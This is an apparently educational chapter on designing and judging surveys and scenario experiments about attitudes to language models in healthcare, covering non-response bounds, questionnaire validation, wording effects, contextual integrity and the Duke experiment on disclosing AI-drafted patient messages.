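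A newer problem with online surveys is that respondents may have a language model answer for them. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) points out that models easily pass the usual attention checks, such as an instruction to select "disagree", so the researchers recorded keystrokes, mouse movements, timing and switches between browser tabs. Suspected model-written answers were longer and more detailed than the others, and telling respondents not to use a model had comparatively little effect. Such answers are especially damaging in a study of norms, because a model's prediction of what people think would be recorded as a person's view.

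Recruiting in a hospital reaches people who would not join a survey panel. For *Patients' perception towards large language models in otorhinolaryngology, head and neck surgery* (2026), a German department invited its patients to complete a questionnaire on paper or online. Only adults who knew German could take part. Patients may also hesitate to criticise the people treating them, although anonymous forms, which this department used, should help.

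Patient committees tend to respond more readily. Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, surveyed a volunteer committee at Duke's health system, and 1,455 of its 2,511 members (57.9%) responded. Duke records members' characteristics when they join, so the team could compare respondents with nonrespondents. Respondents were older (median age 57 against 53), more often non-Hispanic White (63% against 52%) and more likely to have a degree. Few surveys allow this comparison, which is a good reason to recruit from a list that already records its members' characteristics. Even so, everyone on the committee had volunteered to advise a hospital, so they may differ from other patients.

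An open invitation gives researchers the least control over who responds. *Developing professional ethical guidance for healthcare AI use (PEG-AI)* (2025), which concerned healthcare AI in general, sought a broad cross-section of society but received 42 responses, mainly from patients and health professionals. *Barriers and Facilitators to Health Care AI Adoption* (2025), a study in Wales, reached few opponents of AI. It reported results separately by overall attitude, a sensible choice that kept the majority's views from obscuring those of the sceptics.

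Sending interviewers out to find people costs much more, and the sample may still not represent the population. *Health equity and public acceptance of large language models in healthcare* (Li, Chan and colleagues, 2026) used answers that surveyors had collected from 35,861 adults in 150 Chinese cities. Students made up 41.5% of the sample. The team then *weighted* the answers, counting people from under-represented groups more heavily so that the sample matched the census by age and sex. This raised the average age from 34.9 to 47.5 and cut the students' share to 10.4%. Weighting only corrects for characteristics that researchers know for the whole population, which excludes attitudes to AI because no census records them.

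### A survey that 1.46% of people answered

Rao, Nwokemodo-Ihejirika and colleagues (2026), in *Attitudes Toward Large Language Models in Health Care*, surveyed American health professionals about who should oversee language models. In January and February 2025 they invited 22,918 people on the mailing list of a hospital group's innovation centre. Most had subscribed to its newsletter or attended one of its courses. The team received 335 complete responses, a response rate of 1.46%. More than two thirds of respondents were senior physicians, and 78% worked in the Northeast. Only six were in the category for nurses and physician assistants, so the hospital can learn very little from the survey about the views of the nurses who sort its inbox.

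Of the respondents, 87.8% supported guidelines from professional organisations and 66.6% had no confidence in existing oversight. When they marked which bodies should regulate language models, 65.4% chose professional associations and 29% chose technology companies.

One way to see how much non-response matters is to calculate *worst-case bounds*. Let r be the share of invited people who answered, and p the share of respondents who hold a view. If no non-respondent holds it, the share among everyone invited is rp. If every non-respondent holds it, the share is rp + (1 − r). For professional guidelines, the calculation is:

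- Lowest possible support: 294 / 22,918 = 1.3%
- Highest possible support: (294 + 22,583) / 22,918 = 99.8%

The bounds show that any claim about the whole list depends almost entirely on an assumption about the people who did not answer. If 60% of them supported professional guidelines, support across the list would be 60.4%. If 30% did, it would be 30.8%. The bounds do not make 1.3% a likely figure, because people who ignored the email did not necessarily oppose guidelines, and many of them may never have opened it. The usual margin of error, about 3.5 percentage points here, does not account for the uncertainty about people who did not answer, because it assumes that the 335 people were a random sample.

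A second problem is that the bounds describe only the people on the list. Even if all 22,918 had answered, the team would still have surveyed only people interested in healthcare innovation. Rao and colleagues acknowledge both problems, call the study exploratory and warn against applying its results to health professionals in general.

The survey still shows that a few hundred professionals hold these views, and it suggests questions to ask a better sample. The likely bias can also make a result more interesting. Subscribers to an innovation newsletter are probably keener on new technology than their colleagues, yet two thirds of these respondents had no confidence in its oversight. Their colleagues may be at least as doubtful, although subscribers may simply know more about the gaps in oversight.

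A higher response rate narrows the bounds, but they can remain wide. Al Kindi, Al Sumry and colleagues (2025), in *Physicians' Knowledge, Perceptions and Use of Large Language Models in Clinical Practice*, received answers from 146 of about 300 physicians at a hospital in Oman. 87% of respondents were willing to take part in training or discussions on AI ethics, which gives bounds of 42% and 94%. Even with Duke's response rate, 86% of respondents would have to share a view for the bounds alone to guarantee a majority. A hospital surveying its own staff can get a higher response rate because it knows everyone's name and can send reminders. If 240 of 300 clinicians answered and 70% of them favoured disclosure, the true share among all 300 would lie between 56% and 76%.

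### Testing the questionnaire

A questionnaire is *valid* if it measures what it is meant to measure. Rao and colleagues wrote their own questions and revised them until everyone on the team agreed that they were clear. They state that the questionnaire's reliability and validity are unknown. They did not pilot it, so nobody can tell whether respondents understood "regulation" or "bias" as the team did. One result combines "current or contemplated" use of language models, so the 62.7% who answered yes may include people who had never used one.

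Reshetnikov, Vasilev and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Validation of the ATRAI Questionnaire*, tested their questions much more thoroughly. Their questionnaire, ATRAI-LLM, measures physicians' attitudes towards a chatbot in the medical records system used by Moscow's hospitals and clinics. The team adapted an earlier questionnaire for radiologists and revised six items after interviewing experts. Fifteen physicians then tried the draft in a focus group, and team members interviewed participants individually to check how they understood each question. The questionnaire was completed by 714 people, and the team analysed the answers of the 562 who were physicians or clinical directors.

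The team first measured *internal consistency*, the degree to which answers to different items rise and fall together. The usual statistic is Cronbach's alpha:

α = k / (k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total score)

Here k is the number of items. If people who score high on one item also score high on the rest, the total score varies widely and alpha approaches 1. ATRAI-LLM has nine scored items and an alpha of 0.77, above the common threshold of 0.7. Its McDonald's omega, a related statistic, is 0.83.

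Alpha also rises when a questionnaire gets longer. If all items have equal variance, nine items with an average correlation of only about 0.27 give an alpha of 0.77, and twenty items with the same average correlation would give 0.88. A high alpha therefore does not show that the items measure the right thing.

Next, the team examined the *factor structure*, or which items belong together. In confirmatory factor analysis, researchers propose a grouping and test how well it reproduces the correlations in the data. The team tested whether three groups of items, which it called "Willingness to Use", "Implementation Perspective" and "Hopes and Fears", fit the data better than a single group.

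| Measure of fit | Threshold | Three groups | One group |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMSEA: misfit, adjusted for the model's complexity | Below 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| SRMR: typical gap between actual and predicted correlations | Below 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| CFI: improvement over a model in which no items are related | At least 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.74 |
| TLI: like CFI, but with a penalty for complexity | At least 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.65 |

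Three groups of items clearly fit the data better than one. However, the team had regrouped the items after looking at their correlations and appears to have tested the new grouping on the same 562 people. This makes a good fit much easier to achieve, so the grouping needs a test on new respondents.

The total score correlated fairly well (0.68) with physicians' own rating of their attitude from 0 to 10, and weakly (0.32) with how much they reported using the chatbot. The team did not ask anyone to answer twice, arguing that attitudes to language models change too quickly for such a test. All respondents worked in Moscow's health system, so the results may not carry over to other countries.

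ATRAI-LLM is the better-tested questionnaire, but a hospital could not base its rules on the score. Reshetnikov and colleagues define a positive attitude as an intention to use the chatbot. The item closest to a norm, on who should pay for access, fits the scale worst. Its loading (its correlation with its group's underlying factor) is only 0.31, so the two share about 10% of their variance. The team also excluded from the score a question about checking doubtful answers, because it hardly correlated with the other items. That definition and the exclusion make sense for measuring enthusiasm, but a hospital deciding who must check a draft may learn more from the answers to the excluded question than from the score.

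Rao's question about regulators needs a pilot in which people explain what they meant by their answers. Unlike questions whose answers are added into a score, it does not need a high alpha.

### Willingness to use is not approval

Many of these questionnaires grew out of research on technology acceptance. In the Technology Acceptance Model, people's intention to use a system depends mainly on how useful and easy to use they find it. A later model, the Unified Theory of Acceptance and Use of Technology, adds social influence and practical conditions such as support. Sumner and colleagues used it to explain why users' characteristics matter. Both models help an employer predict whether staff will use new software.

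Questions about whether people use a language model, or intend to, do not measure whether they think its use is right. A doctor with 80 unread messages may use a tool every day to draft replies and still believe that the hospital should tell patients about the tool. A pathologist who never writes to patients may approve of it but not intend to use it. Patients only receive the replies, so asking whether they would use the tool would not show whether they approve of it.

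*Why (not) use AI?* (2025) asked separately whether various AI applications should exist and whether respondents would use them, and people answered the two questions differently. Among the professional roles tested, an AI primary school teacher scored lowest on both questions. An AI lawyer scored second lowest on whether it should exist, while an AI telemarketer scored second lowest on whether respondents would use it.

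Social influence in acceptance models resembles a normative expectation, but it usually covers only whether to use the system, not under what conditions. Reshetnikov and colleagues also link their "Hopes and Fears" items to social expectations, although those items cover the profession's prestige and physicians' salaries. Researchers in Ottawa took a better approach for *Whose Voice is it Anyway?* (2026), asking medical students and their coaches about their experience with AI in reflective writing, the norms they perceived and their views on policy as separate topics.

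A questionnaire's label does not reliably show what it measures. Olpak (2026), in *Contemporary AI attitude scale research*, reviewed 51 studies of scales intended to measure attitudes to AI and found that the scales had between one and six dimensions. One scale with two dimensions separated positive from negative attitudes, while another separated effects on work from clinical benefits. Li and colleagues define "acceptance" as willingness to use language models, but their respondents marked a scale from "completely unacceptable" to "completely acceptable". The average of 64.3 out of 100 could therefore reflect willingness to use the models or a judgement that using them is acceptable. The description that respondents read also combined answering medical questions, helping with diagnosis and automating administration, so the score does not apply to any one of these uses.

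### How wording changes the result

Vladika and colleagues asked about answering patients' questions in two ways and got very different results. When respondents rated how relevant various uses of language models were to their daily work, answering patients' questions came last, with averages around 2.4 out of 5. The questionnaire also described a specialist who, during a pandemic, saves time by generating replies to patients and reviewing them before sending. To this idea, 79% were open, including 33 of the 36 physicians. The team concluded that physicians want to check the replies themselves. That is plausible, but the scenario also included a pandemic and saving time, whereas the first question was about relevance, and many students and administrators do not answer patients' questions at all. The team had piloted the questionnaire with two physicians, probably too few to notice such differences.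 Researchers would have to vary one detail at a time, as in scenario experiments, to learn which one mattered.

Some survey questions ask about two things at once. *Patient Perceptions on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey on AI-written research documents, asked respondents to rate the statement that AI "always produces accurate and appropriate text and images". The researchers acknowledge that someone who finds the text accurate but tactless has no good way to answer.

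Questions that let people tick all the answers that apply do not show which of those answers they prefer. Rao's respondents could tick several regulators, and on average each ticked about two of the four main ones. Of all respondents, 65.4% ticked professional associations, 60% ticked hospitals and healthcare organisations, and 51.9% ticked government agencies. These figures do not show that respondents preferred associations to government. On a similar question about methods, 294 of the 335 respondents supported professional guidelines and 202 supported rules enforced by government, so at least 161 must have supported both. An empty box is hard to interpret too, since it can mean opposition, indifference or haste. A forced choice is clearer. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey on AI in general, respondents chose between two proposals that could differ in whether government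 authorities or technology firms would write the rules.

Some people tend to agree with any statement, a habit called *agreement bias* or acquiescence. Suppose 60% of patients want the hospital to disclose its use of a model and 40% do not, but a tenth of each group agrees with whatever it reads. The statement "The hospital should tell patients" would then get 64% agreement, and "The hospital need not tell patients" would get 46%. These add up to 110%, which reveals the bias. Researchers can show each version to a random half of respondents and average the support for disclosure, here 64% and 54%, to get 59%. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) includes paired statements about supporting or opposing regulation that slows AI development, although the study did not vary its wording systematically.

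Questions about "concern" are among the least useful for writing rules because almost everyone gives the same answer, whether they want a ban or would be content with an annual audit. In Rao's survey, 96.4% of respondents were at least slightly concerned about bias, and in Oman, 96.6% of physicians had ethical concerns about language models. Concern also does not predict whether people will avoid the tool. Of the 146 Omani physicians, 133 were likely to use language models in future practice or research, so at least 128 were both concerned and likely to use them. *Attitudes Towards Artificial Intelligence in Nursing and Associated Factors* (2026) makes a similar point about nurses, whose concerns may reflect professional caution rather than resistance.

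Asking people which concerns they have does little to show which policies they prefer. Rao and colleagues compared respondents who worried about errors, bias, privacy, overreliance and lack of transparency, and 77% to 83% of every group supported regular audits. A hospital would learn more by asking clinicians to choose between two policies it could afford, such as having a nurse check every draft or a doctor check only those with test results. It should also let them reject both.

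### A checklist for judging a survey

1. **Who could not have answered?** Compare the respondents with the list of stakeholders, and look for people whom the eligibility rules or the language of the questionnaire excluded.
2. **How many people did the researchers invite?** Calculate the worst-case bounds. If nobody knows the number, the percentages describe only the respondents.
3. **Why did these people answer?** Consider what they had signed up for, whether they received payment, and how they might differ from those who did not respond.
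4. **What does the exact question measure?** Read the questionnaire itself, and check whether the item concerns people's own use, their own judgement or what they think others expect.
5. **Did anyone outside the team test the questions?** A high alpha cannot replace a pilot with people like the intended respondents.
6. **Could people who want different rules give the same answer?** If so, the result cannot help anyone choose between those rules.
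7. **Do the numbers agree?** In the article by Sumner and colleagues, the same 294 of 624 users appear in the abstract as people who found the models' output unhelpful and in the results as people who found it useful.

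## Testing acceptable use with varied scenarios

When a survey question describes a whole situation, as the pandemic scenario in the Bavarian survey did, respondents judge all its details together. In a scenario experiment, also called a factorial vignette study, researchers randomly vary the details and ask respondents to rate each version. Differences between the ratings show how much each detail matters.

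### Building the experiment

Researchers first choose the *factors*, which are the details they will vary, and the *levels*, which are the versions of each detail. The hospital could use three factors:

- **Message:** the patient asks about a repeat prescription, a side effect or scan results.
- **Check:** a doctor, a nurse or nobody reads the draft before it goes out.
- **Disclosure:** the hospital tells the patient that a language model wrote the draft, or it does not.

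These make 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 scenarios. One would read: "A patient asks about her scan results. A language model drafts the reply, and a nurse checks it. The hospital does not tell the patient about the model." Respondents rate how acceptable this is from 0 to 100. Researchers could do the same with forum posts, varying the topic, how much of the text a model wrote, and whether the member admits it.

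A computer then draws the levels at random for each scenario. Disclosure is drawn independently of the other two factors, so the scenarios with disclosure contain, on average, the same mix of messages and checks as the scenarios without it. Any systematic difference in ratings between these two groups must therefore come from disclosure. Nobody has to rate all 18 scenarios. If 300 people rate six each, the hospital gets 1,800 ratings, about 900 with disclosure and 900 without.

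Ratings from the same person resemble each other, because some people are strict about everything and others are lenient. Researchers therefore usually analyse them with a *linear mixed model*:

yᵢⱼ = β₀ + β₁x₁ᵢⱼ + β₂x₂ᵢⱼ + … + βₖxₖᵢⱼ + uᵢ + εᵢⱼ

- **yᵢⱼ** is the rating that person i gives to scenario j.
- **β₀**, the intercept, is the average rating of a baseline scenario that the researchers choose, such as a repeat prescription, a doctor's check and disclosure.
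- **x₁ᵢⱼ to xₖᵢⱼ** are switches. Each is 1 if the scenario has a particular level that differs from the baseline, and 0 otherwise. A factor with three levels needs two switches.
- **β₁ to βₖ** are the effects, in points, of turning each switch on.
- **uᵢ** is how far person i's ratings tend to lie above or below the average.
- **εᵢⱼ** is whatever the rest of the model leaves unexplained in that one rating.

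Suppose the baseline rating is 70, not disclosing the use of a language model lowers it by 15 points, and one respondent is 20 points stricter than average. The statistical model then predicts that this person will rate an undisclosed but otherwise identical draft at 70 − 15 − 20 = 35. The statistical model is "mixed" because it combines effects that are the same for everyone (the βs) with a term that varies from person to person (u).

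In this form, the model subtracts the same 15 points for hiding the language model, whatever the message is about. If researchers suspect that hiding it lowers ratings more for messages about scan results, they can add an *interaction*, a term that applies only when the scenario has both features. Interactions are harder to estimate because fewer ratings provide evidence about them.

### Contextual integrity as a source of factors

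Researchers can take factors from a theory of privacy as well as from interviews. Under Helen Nissenbaum's theory of *contextual integrity*, people keep their privacy when information flows according to the norms of the context it came from. A patient who tells a doctor about her depression keeps her privacy, however sensitive the information is, but she loses it if the doctor tells her employer. The theory describes each flow of information with five parameters, and researchers can vary any of them.

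| Parameter | The hospital's case | A variation to test |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The patient | A relative writing on the patient's behalf |
| Subject (the person the information is about) | The patient | The patient's child |
| Recipient | The doctor | The company that supplies the language model |
| Type of information | A question about a side effect | A question about mental health |
| Transmission principle (the condition on which the information flows) | In confidence | The recipient may keep the message to train future models |

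The theory covers only information flows. Whether a nurse may check a draft in place of a doctor is mostly a question of competence and responsibility, so the hospital needs another source for that factor.

Many computer scientists now use contextual integrity to assess language models, and some specialists think they do it badly. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025), in *Position*, list four claims that make up the theory:

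1. Privacy means that information flows appropriately, and does not mean secrecy.
2. A flow is appropriate if it conforms to the norms of its context.
3. A full description of a flow needs all five parameters.
4. The norms themselves need an ethical assessment, which covers who gains and who loses, what happens to values such as fairness, and whether the flow serves the purposes of the context.

A review of nine studies of language models found that all nine used something else in place of norms, such as laws or people's survey answers, and that none made the ethical assessment. *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (2026) similarly criticizes attempts to fix the norms in advance from legal codes, crowdsourced answers or the researchers' own judgement.

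Shvartzshnaider and Duddu give the example of the American requirement that doctors report certain diseases to the authorities. Patients may well find this inappropriate because it breaches confidentiality, but it serves public health. Researchers who treated patients' ratings as the norm would record a privacy violation, even though the reporting might not be one under the theory.

The criticism is fair, but the ratings still have some value. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu accept surveys as a starting point. Since ratings record only attitudes, the hospital could also ask patients to estimate how many out of 100 other patients would object.

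### 9,000 judgments about ChatGPT conversations

*Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports the most detailed scenario experiment on chatbot privacy. The study recruited 300 ChatGPT users in the United States through an online panel. Each participant read 30 short scenarios in which someone had shared the participant's ChatGPT conversations. The scenarios varied in seven factors. Participants rated each one on a 100-point scale for how appropriate this use of the data was and how much it would concern them, which produced 9,000 ratings of each kind.

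| Factor | Levels |
|---|---|
| Recipient | A hospital, a big technology company, a government agency, an insurance company, a university computer scientist, a university social scientist or a charitable foundation |
| Recipient's location | The United States, the European Union or China |
| Purpose | Eight purposes, including improving users' experience with AI, training future models, personalising advertising and fighting terrorism |
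| Content | All conversations, or only those about work, social life, health, or legal and ethical guidance |
| Consent | The user was asked for consent in advance, was informed, or was not informed |
| Anonymity | Conversations anonymised or not |
| Identifying details | Removed or not |

There are 10,080 possible combinations, more than the number of judgments, so the team fitted a linear mixed model for each kind of rating instead of comparing the combinations one by one. In the baseline scenario for appropriateness, an American hospital receives all of a user's conversations to improve users' experience with AI. The user was asked for consent, and the conversations are anonymised and contain no identifying details. Removing these three safeguards one after another lowers the predicted rating as follows.

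| Scenario | Change | Predicted appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline with all three safeguards | | 41.4 |
| Nobody informs the user | −4.15 | 37.2 |
| The conversations are also not anonymised | −1.36 | 35.9 |
| Identifying details also stay in | −2.03 | 33.8 |

Even the baseline is well below 50, the neutral point, with a standard error of 1.69 and a 95% confidence interval of about 38 to 45. On average, respondents therefore disapproved of sharing the conversations even with every safeguard in the experiment. The ratings of concern are consistent with this, averaging 67.3 across all scenarios.

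However, the average does not show how many people disapproved. The ratings varied widely, with a standard deviation of 31.3 points, and all three safeguards together shift the predicted rating by only 7.5. People's general attitudes made more difference. A respondent who scored 50 points higher than another on privacy concerns about ChatGPT rated sharing about 9.5 points less appropriate, even when the scenario included a request for consent. A hospital looking for a norm would also want to know what share of respondents rated each scenario above 50.

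Tran and colleagues conclude that being asked in advance and having personal information removed matter most to users. Their statistical model does not fully support the claim about being asked. Leaving people uninformed lowered the ratings, but the experiment found no difference between informing them and asking for consent. Scenarios in which the user was only informed scored 0.37 points lower than those with a request for consent, with a standard error of 0.71. The wording may explain the lack of difference, since the scenarios mention a request for consent but not whether the user agreed.

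The article's main results table also contains several errors:

- For "informed", it prints a t value of −5.42 beside a p value of 0.60. Dividing the estimate by its standard error gives −0.52, which fits the p value.
- For "not anonymised", it prints a p value below 0.001 beside a t value of −2.36, which corresponds to about 0.02.
- In the appropriateness model, the figures for China and the European Union are identical to those for the technology company and the computer scientist. Somebody evidently copied them from the wrong rows.

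The first two errors do not change which effects are statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Because of the third, the table has no usable estimate of how location affects appropriateness. Location had no detectable effect in the model for concern, which has its own figures.

### Effects the experiment could have missed

The team found no detectable effect of recipient, purpose, content or location, and suggested that people find sharing chatbot data problematic regardless of who receives it or why. This would be surprising, because contextual integrity predicts that the recipient and the type of information matter a great deal. A 95% confidence interval, which extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate, shows which effects remain possible.

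| Change from the baseline | Estimated effect on appropriateness | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Technology company instead of hospital | +1.3 | −0.8 to 3.4 |
| Insurance company instead of hospital | +0.3 | −1.9 to 2.5 |
| Advertising instead of improving users' experience | −0.7 | −3.0 to 1.6 |
| Fighting terrorism instead of improving users' experience | −1.4 | −3.6 to 0.8 |
| Conversations about social life instead of all conversations | −1.5 | −3.1 to 0.1 |

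The experiment rules out a ten-point difference between a hospital and an insurer, but not one of about two points, which is as large as the effect of leaving identifying details in. The design also made the effects of anonymity easier to detect than those of the recipient, because each level of anonymity appeared in about 4,500 judgments and each of the seven recipients in about 1,290. The standard errors for recipients were about 1.1, so a recipient's effect would have to be around three points for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. An effect of anonymity would have to be only 1.6 points.

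Some respondents may also have read too quickly to notice the recipient. In a pilot, the team made people spend at least five seconds on each scenario. This lengthened the survey considerably, so some people must have been spending less than five seconds on a paragraph with seven varying details. The rule also annoyed participants, and the team dropped it. The details always appeared in the same order. The recipient, location and purpose shared the first sentence, and the three factors with detectable effects came last, each in its own sentence.

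Random combination also made about a quarter of the scenarios nearly contradictory, with conversations that were anonymised but still contained identifying information. None of the scenarios specified the sender, one of the five parameters, so respondents may have pictured the company behind ChatGPT, a hacker or themselves sharing the conversations.

The most serious problem is that the model estimated the effect of each factor separately. Suppose people rate sharing conversations about health with a hospital 10 points above average and sharing conversations about work with it 10 points below, and the reverse for a technology company. Averaged over both topics, the two recipients would score the same, so the model would show no effect of the recipient even though it mattered to people in every scenario. Contextual integrity predicts this kind of pattern. The team tested interactions only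 between people's general privacy attitudes and two of the factors, consent and location, and acknowledges that its methods cannot isolate more complex flows.

The experiment is good evidence that Americans who use ChatGPT dislike having their conversations shared, and that telling them about the sharing and removing identifying details reduces this dislike slightly, but it is weak evidence that they don't care who receives the conversations. Concluding that consent is all that matters would also reduce contextual integrity to one of its parameters, a mistake Shvartzshnaider and Duddu warn against.

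*Prevalence Overshadows Concerns?*, by Liu, Hu and colleagues, uses a design that avoids some of these problems. In 2024 the team surveyed 846 people in China about consulting a language model on health questions. They combined four recipients, four types of information and up to ten transmission principles (the conditions under which information is shared) into 144 flows. Each person rated only a few, in blocks that kept the type of information fixed. One block varied only the recipient and stated no conditions, and the other varied only the condition, so respondents could see what differed. The team also asked respondents whether they had assumed the user's consent throughout, which is useful to ask whenever a scenario leaves consent out.

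### What people say and what they share

In the American study, 82% of respondents called chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive, yet 47% had discussed health or wellness with ChatGPT and 27% had used it for mental health support. At least 29% must have both called the conversations sensitive and discussed health, since 82% and 47% add up to 129%. On average, respondents doubted that their conversations would stay private. In the Chinese study, 88.4% of participants were concerned about health privacy, but 73.2% gave the team's chatbot personal information such as their age, so at least 62% shared such information despite being concerned.

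Researchers call such gaps the *privacy paradox*. Contextual integrity offers a better explanation than the idea that people do not mean what they say about privacy. Telling a chatbot about a rash to get advice is a different flow of information from the company passing the conversation to an insurer, so a person can accept the first and reject the second without contradiction. Patients likewise tell doctors things they would not want an employer to know. Many people in the Chinese study gave their details to get more personal advice, and 244 said they trusted the model to keep the information confidential.

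People may also not know what happens to their data. Gumusel, Yan and Otenen, in *From Awareness to Practice*, surveyed 267 American users of language models and found low awareness of privacy policies. In group chats, one member can also bring in a chatbot that the others never notice. *Bot Among Us* (2026) surveyed 374 people who had used chatbots on messaging services such as WhatsApp and Discord, and found that many were unaware of bots in their own group chats. People who keep talking in front of a bot they haven't noticed have not accepted it, so moderators need to ask members what a bot should be allowed to read, as *Bot Among Us* does.

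*PrivacySIM* (Flemings and Annavaram, 2026), a more technical study, seems to support the paradox. It took the answers of 1,000 people from five surveys, including the American and Chinese ones, and used nine language models to predict each person's answers about sharing data, based on what else that person had reported. The best model got 40.4% right. Predictions based only on people's general privacy attitudes were often worse than those based only on their experience with AI, and Flemings and Annavaram suggest that stated attitudes diverge from behaviour.

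But most of this "behaviour" consists of answers to other survey questions, such as how appropriate people find a use of their data. The comparison mainly shows that general attitudes predict specific judgments poorly, which is a good reason for surveys to describe specific situations. The models' accuracy was low, and lowest on the health consultations, which suggests that a hospital should not use a language model's answers in place of its patients' answers.

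Patients who type their symptoms into a hospital's portal want an answer, but the hospital should not conclude from their using it that they accept the software company keeping what they typed.

### The disclosure experiment at Duke

The experiment by Cavalier and colleagues comes closest to the hospital's question about telling patients. It ran in late 2023 with the 1,455 members of Duke's patient committee who responded. Participants read a hypothetical patient's message with a reply, and the team varied three things:

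- **Topic:** a request for a medication refill, a question about a side effect, or a scan showing a possible cancer.
- **Actual author:** doctors wrote one version of each reply and GPT-3.5 wrote the other. Doctors checked the model's replies and made minimal changes.
- **Stated author:** participants learned that a human had written the reply, that AI had written it, or nothing.

This gives 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 combinations. Over three weeks, participants received one scenario on each topic. They rated their satisfaction, the usefulness of the information and how cared for they felt, each on a five-point scale. The team assigned the actual and stated authors independently, which let it separate the effect of the text from the effect of the label. As a result, some participants read a false statement about who had written the reply.

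Participants preferred the model's text by 0.30 points for satisfaction, 0.28 for usefulness and 0.43 for feeling cared for. They were less satisfied when told that AI had written the reply, a drop called the *disclosure penalty*. Their satisfaction was 0.13 points lower than when they were told that a human had written it (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.22), and 0.09 points lower than when they were told nothing (0.01 to 0.17).

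The team found no interaction between the actual and the stated author, so the two effects can be added. The table shows the implied satisfaction for each combination, relative to a doctor's reply labeled as human-written.

| | Label: human | No label | Label: AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' text | 0 | −0.04 | −0.13 |
| GPT-3.5's text | +0.30 | +0.26 | +0.17 |

An AI reply labelled as AI thus scores 0.30 − 0.13 = 0.17 points higher than a human reply labelled as human. A hospital that has already decided to use the model can tell patients or stay silent, but it cannot honestly claim that a doctor wrote the text, so the relevant comparison is between the last two cells of the bottom row. Telling patients lowers satisfaction by 0.09 points: 78% of participants were satisfied when told about AI, compared with 81% when told nothing.

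The 0.30 points rest on only six texts, one by each author for each topic. The confidence interval reflects the number of participants, but not the possibility that other doctors would have written better replies. People may have liked the model's replies because they were longer and more detailed. The review of patient messaging described earlier also found that drafts were generally longer than clinicians' replies. In *Patients prefer ChatGPT to institutional websites for questions on radiation-based imaging exams* (2026), patients in several countries rated ChatGPT's answers 0.70 points higher on a seven-point scale than text from hospital websites, and praised the more detailed explanations. GPT-3.5 is far weaker than current models, so the gain from the text may be different today.

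The team had expected patients to mind AI less for a medication refill than for a possible cancer, but seriousness did not significantly change the effect of disclosure. The team suggested that patients had not yet formed views about which uses are acceptable, but acknowledged that its sample may have been too small. The second explanation deserves more weight because estimates of an interaction are much less precise than estimates of a simple effect. The margin of error for the interaction between actual and stated author would be roughly 0.17 points, more than the whole disclosure penalty, and it would be larger still for seriousness, which has three levels.

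### Satisfaction and the duty to tell

The Duke experiment measured how satisfied people were with a reply, but the team did not ask them whether the hospital owes patients an explanation of who wrote it. The team acknowledges that it inferred preferences about disclosure from satisfaction. But a patient may enjoy a warm message more without a line about AI and still be angry to learn later that the hospital left the line out. Participants who received no label could not object to its absence, because they did not know there was anything to disclose.

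Cavalier and colleagues considered never disclosing the source of a message, always disclosing it, and letting each patient choose. They call the last option ethically reasonable but hard to put into practice. They argue for disclosure because patients have a right to information relevant to their care, including the source of a message, and because hiding it would widen the imbalance of power between patients and clinicians. They add that the loss of satisfaction was too small to outweigh these reasons.

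If patients are entitled to know, that would be true even if disclosure lowered satisfaction by a full point. The small drop only makes the duty easier to fulfil. The bioethicist Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby, whom the team cites, raises the more practical objection that a bare notice may mean little to patients and a full technical explanation may overwhelm them.

To find a suitable wording, the team asked participants to rank five statements, and 893 replied. The favourite was also the shortest: "This message was written by Dr. T. with the support of automated tools." Duke's health system decided to adopt it, although only 33% of participants ranked it first. Participants could not choose to have no statement, so the ranking cannot show whether people want disclosure at all. The favourite also does not mention AI, and it names the doctor as the author even if a model wrote nearly every word.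 Patients may have liked it because it discloses so little. A hospital should check what patients think the statement means before adopting it.

### Evidence on disclosure from 2026

Later research supports the finding that the text matters more than the label. In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* (2026), a survey experiment, people found advice more credible when it was attributed to a nurse than to AI, but whether the advice matched their intuitions had a larger effect. One drawback is that correct advice can be counterintuitive. Like the Duke experiment, the study measured how people react to advice, not what they think they are owed.

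Patients disagree about whether doctors should tell them when they use AI. *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* (2026) reports interviews about AI in diagnosis, not language models specifically. One patient compared the doctor to a plumber, whose customers don't need to know which tools he uses: "It's his tool, he doesn't need to tell me." Another wanted to know because the AI would have influenced the doctor's opinion. Physicians were also divided. In a scenario experiment, an average rating near the middle of the scale could hide two groups with opposing views, so researchers should also look at the spread of the ratings.

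What the notice says also matters. *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care* (2026), a survey experiment on AI devices, found that trust rose most when people learned that a health professional oversees the device, that a regulator has approved it, that it performs well, and what it adds to their care. Details about how developers validated the device had less effect. This suggests testing a line such as "Your doctor has read and approved this message" on drafted replies, provided it is true.

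The AI's role may matter too. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues (2026) designed two scenario experiments around what kind of support an AI system gives a physician and when. The hospital could likewise vary whether the model wrote the first draft or only polished the doctor's text.

Ratings of hypothetical messages cannot show how trust develops over years of real care. *Is More Perceived Empathy Better?* (2026), a commentary on a review of language models in patient communication, notes that none of the reviewed studies measured trust directly. It argues that health systems should treat disclosure "as policy, not etiquette" and study its effects in trials that follow patients over time.

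Until such trials exist, the hospital can at least ask patients to judge its conduct instead of the message. Respondents would learn in every scenario that a model wrote the draft, then rate how acceptable it is for the hospital to tell the patient or to say nothing. The scenarios would also vary the type of message and who checks the draft, so the ratings would show whether people think the hospital owes patients disclosure for scan results but not for refills. Finding out how long patients would wait for a doctor to check the draft would require a forced choice between options instead of ratings.

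## Measuring trade-offs with choice experiments

Choice experiments ask people to make many choices between options, to measure how much of one feature they will give up for another. For example, patients might choose between a doctor-checked reply in two days and an unchecked reply within the hour. If they rated one scenario at a time, they could give top marks to a doctor's check, a reply within the hour and a notice about the language model, even if the hospital has too few doctors to provide all three.

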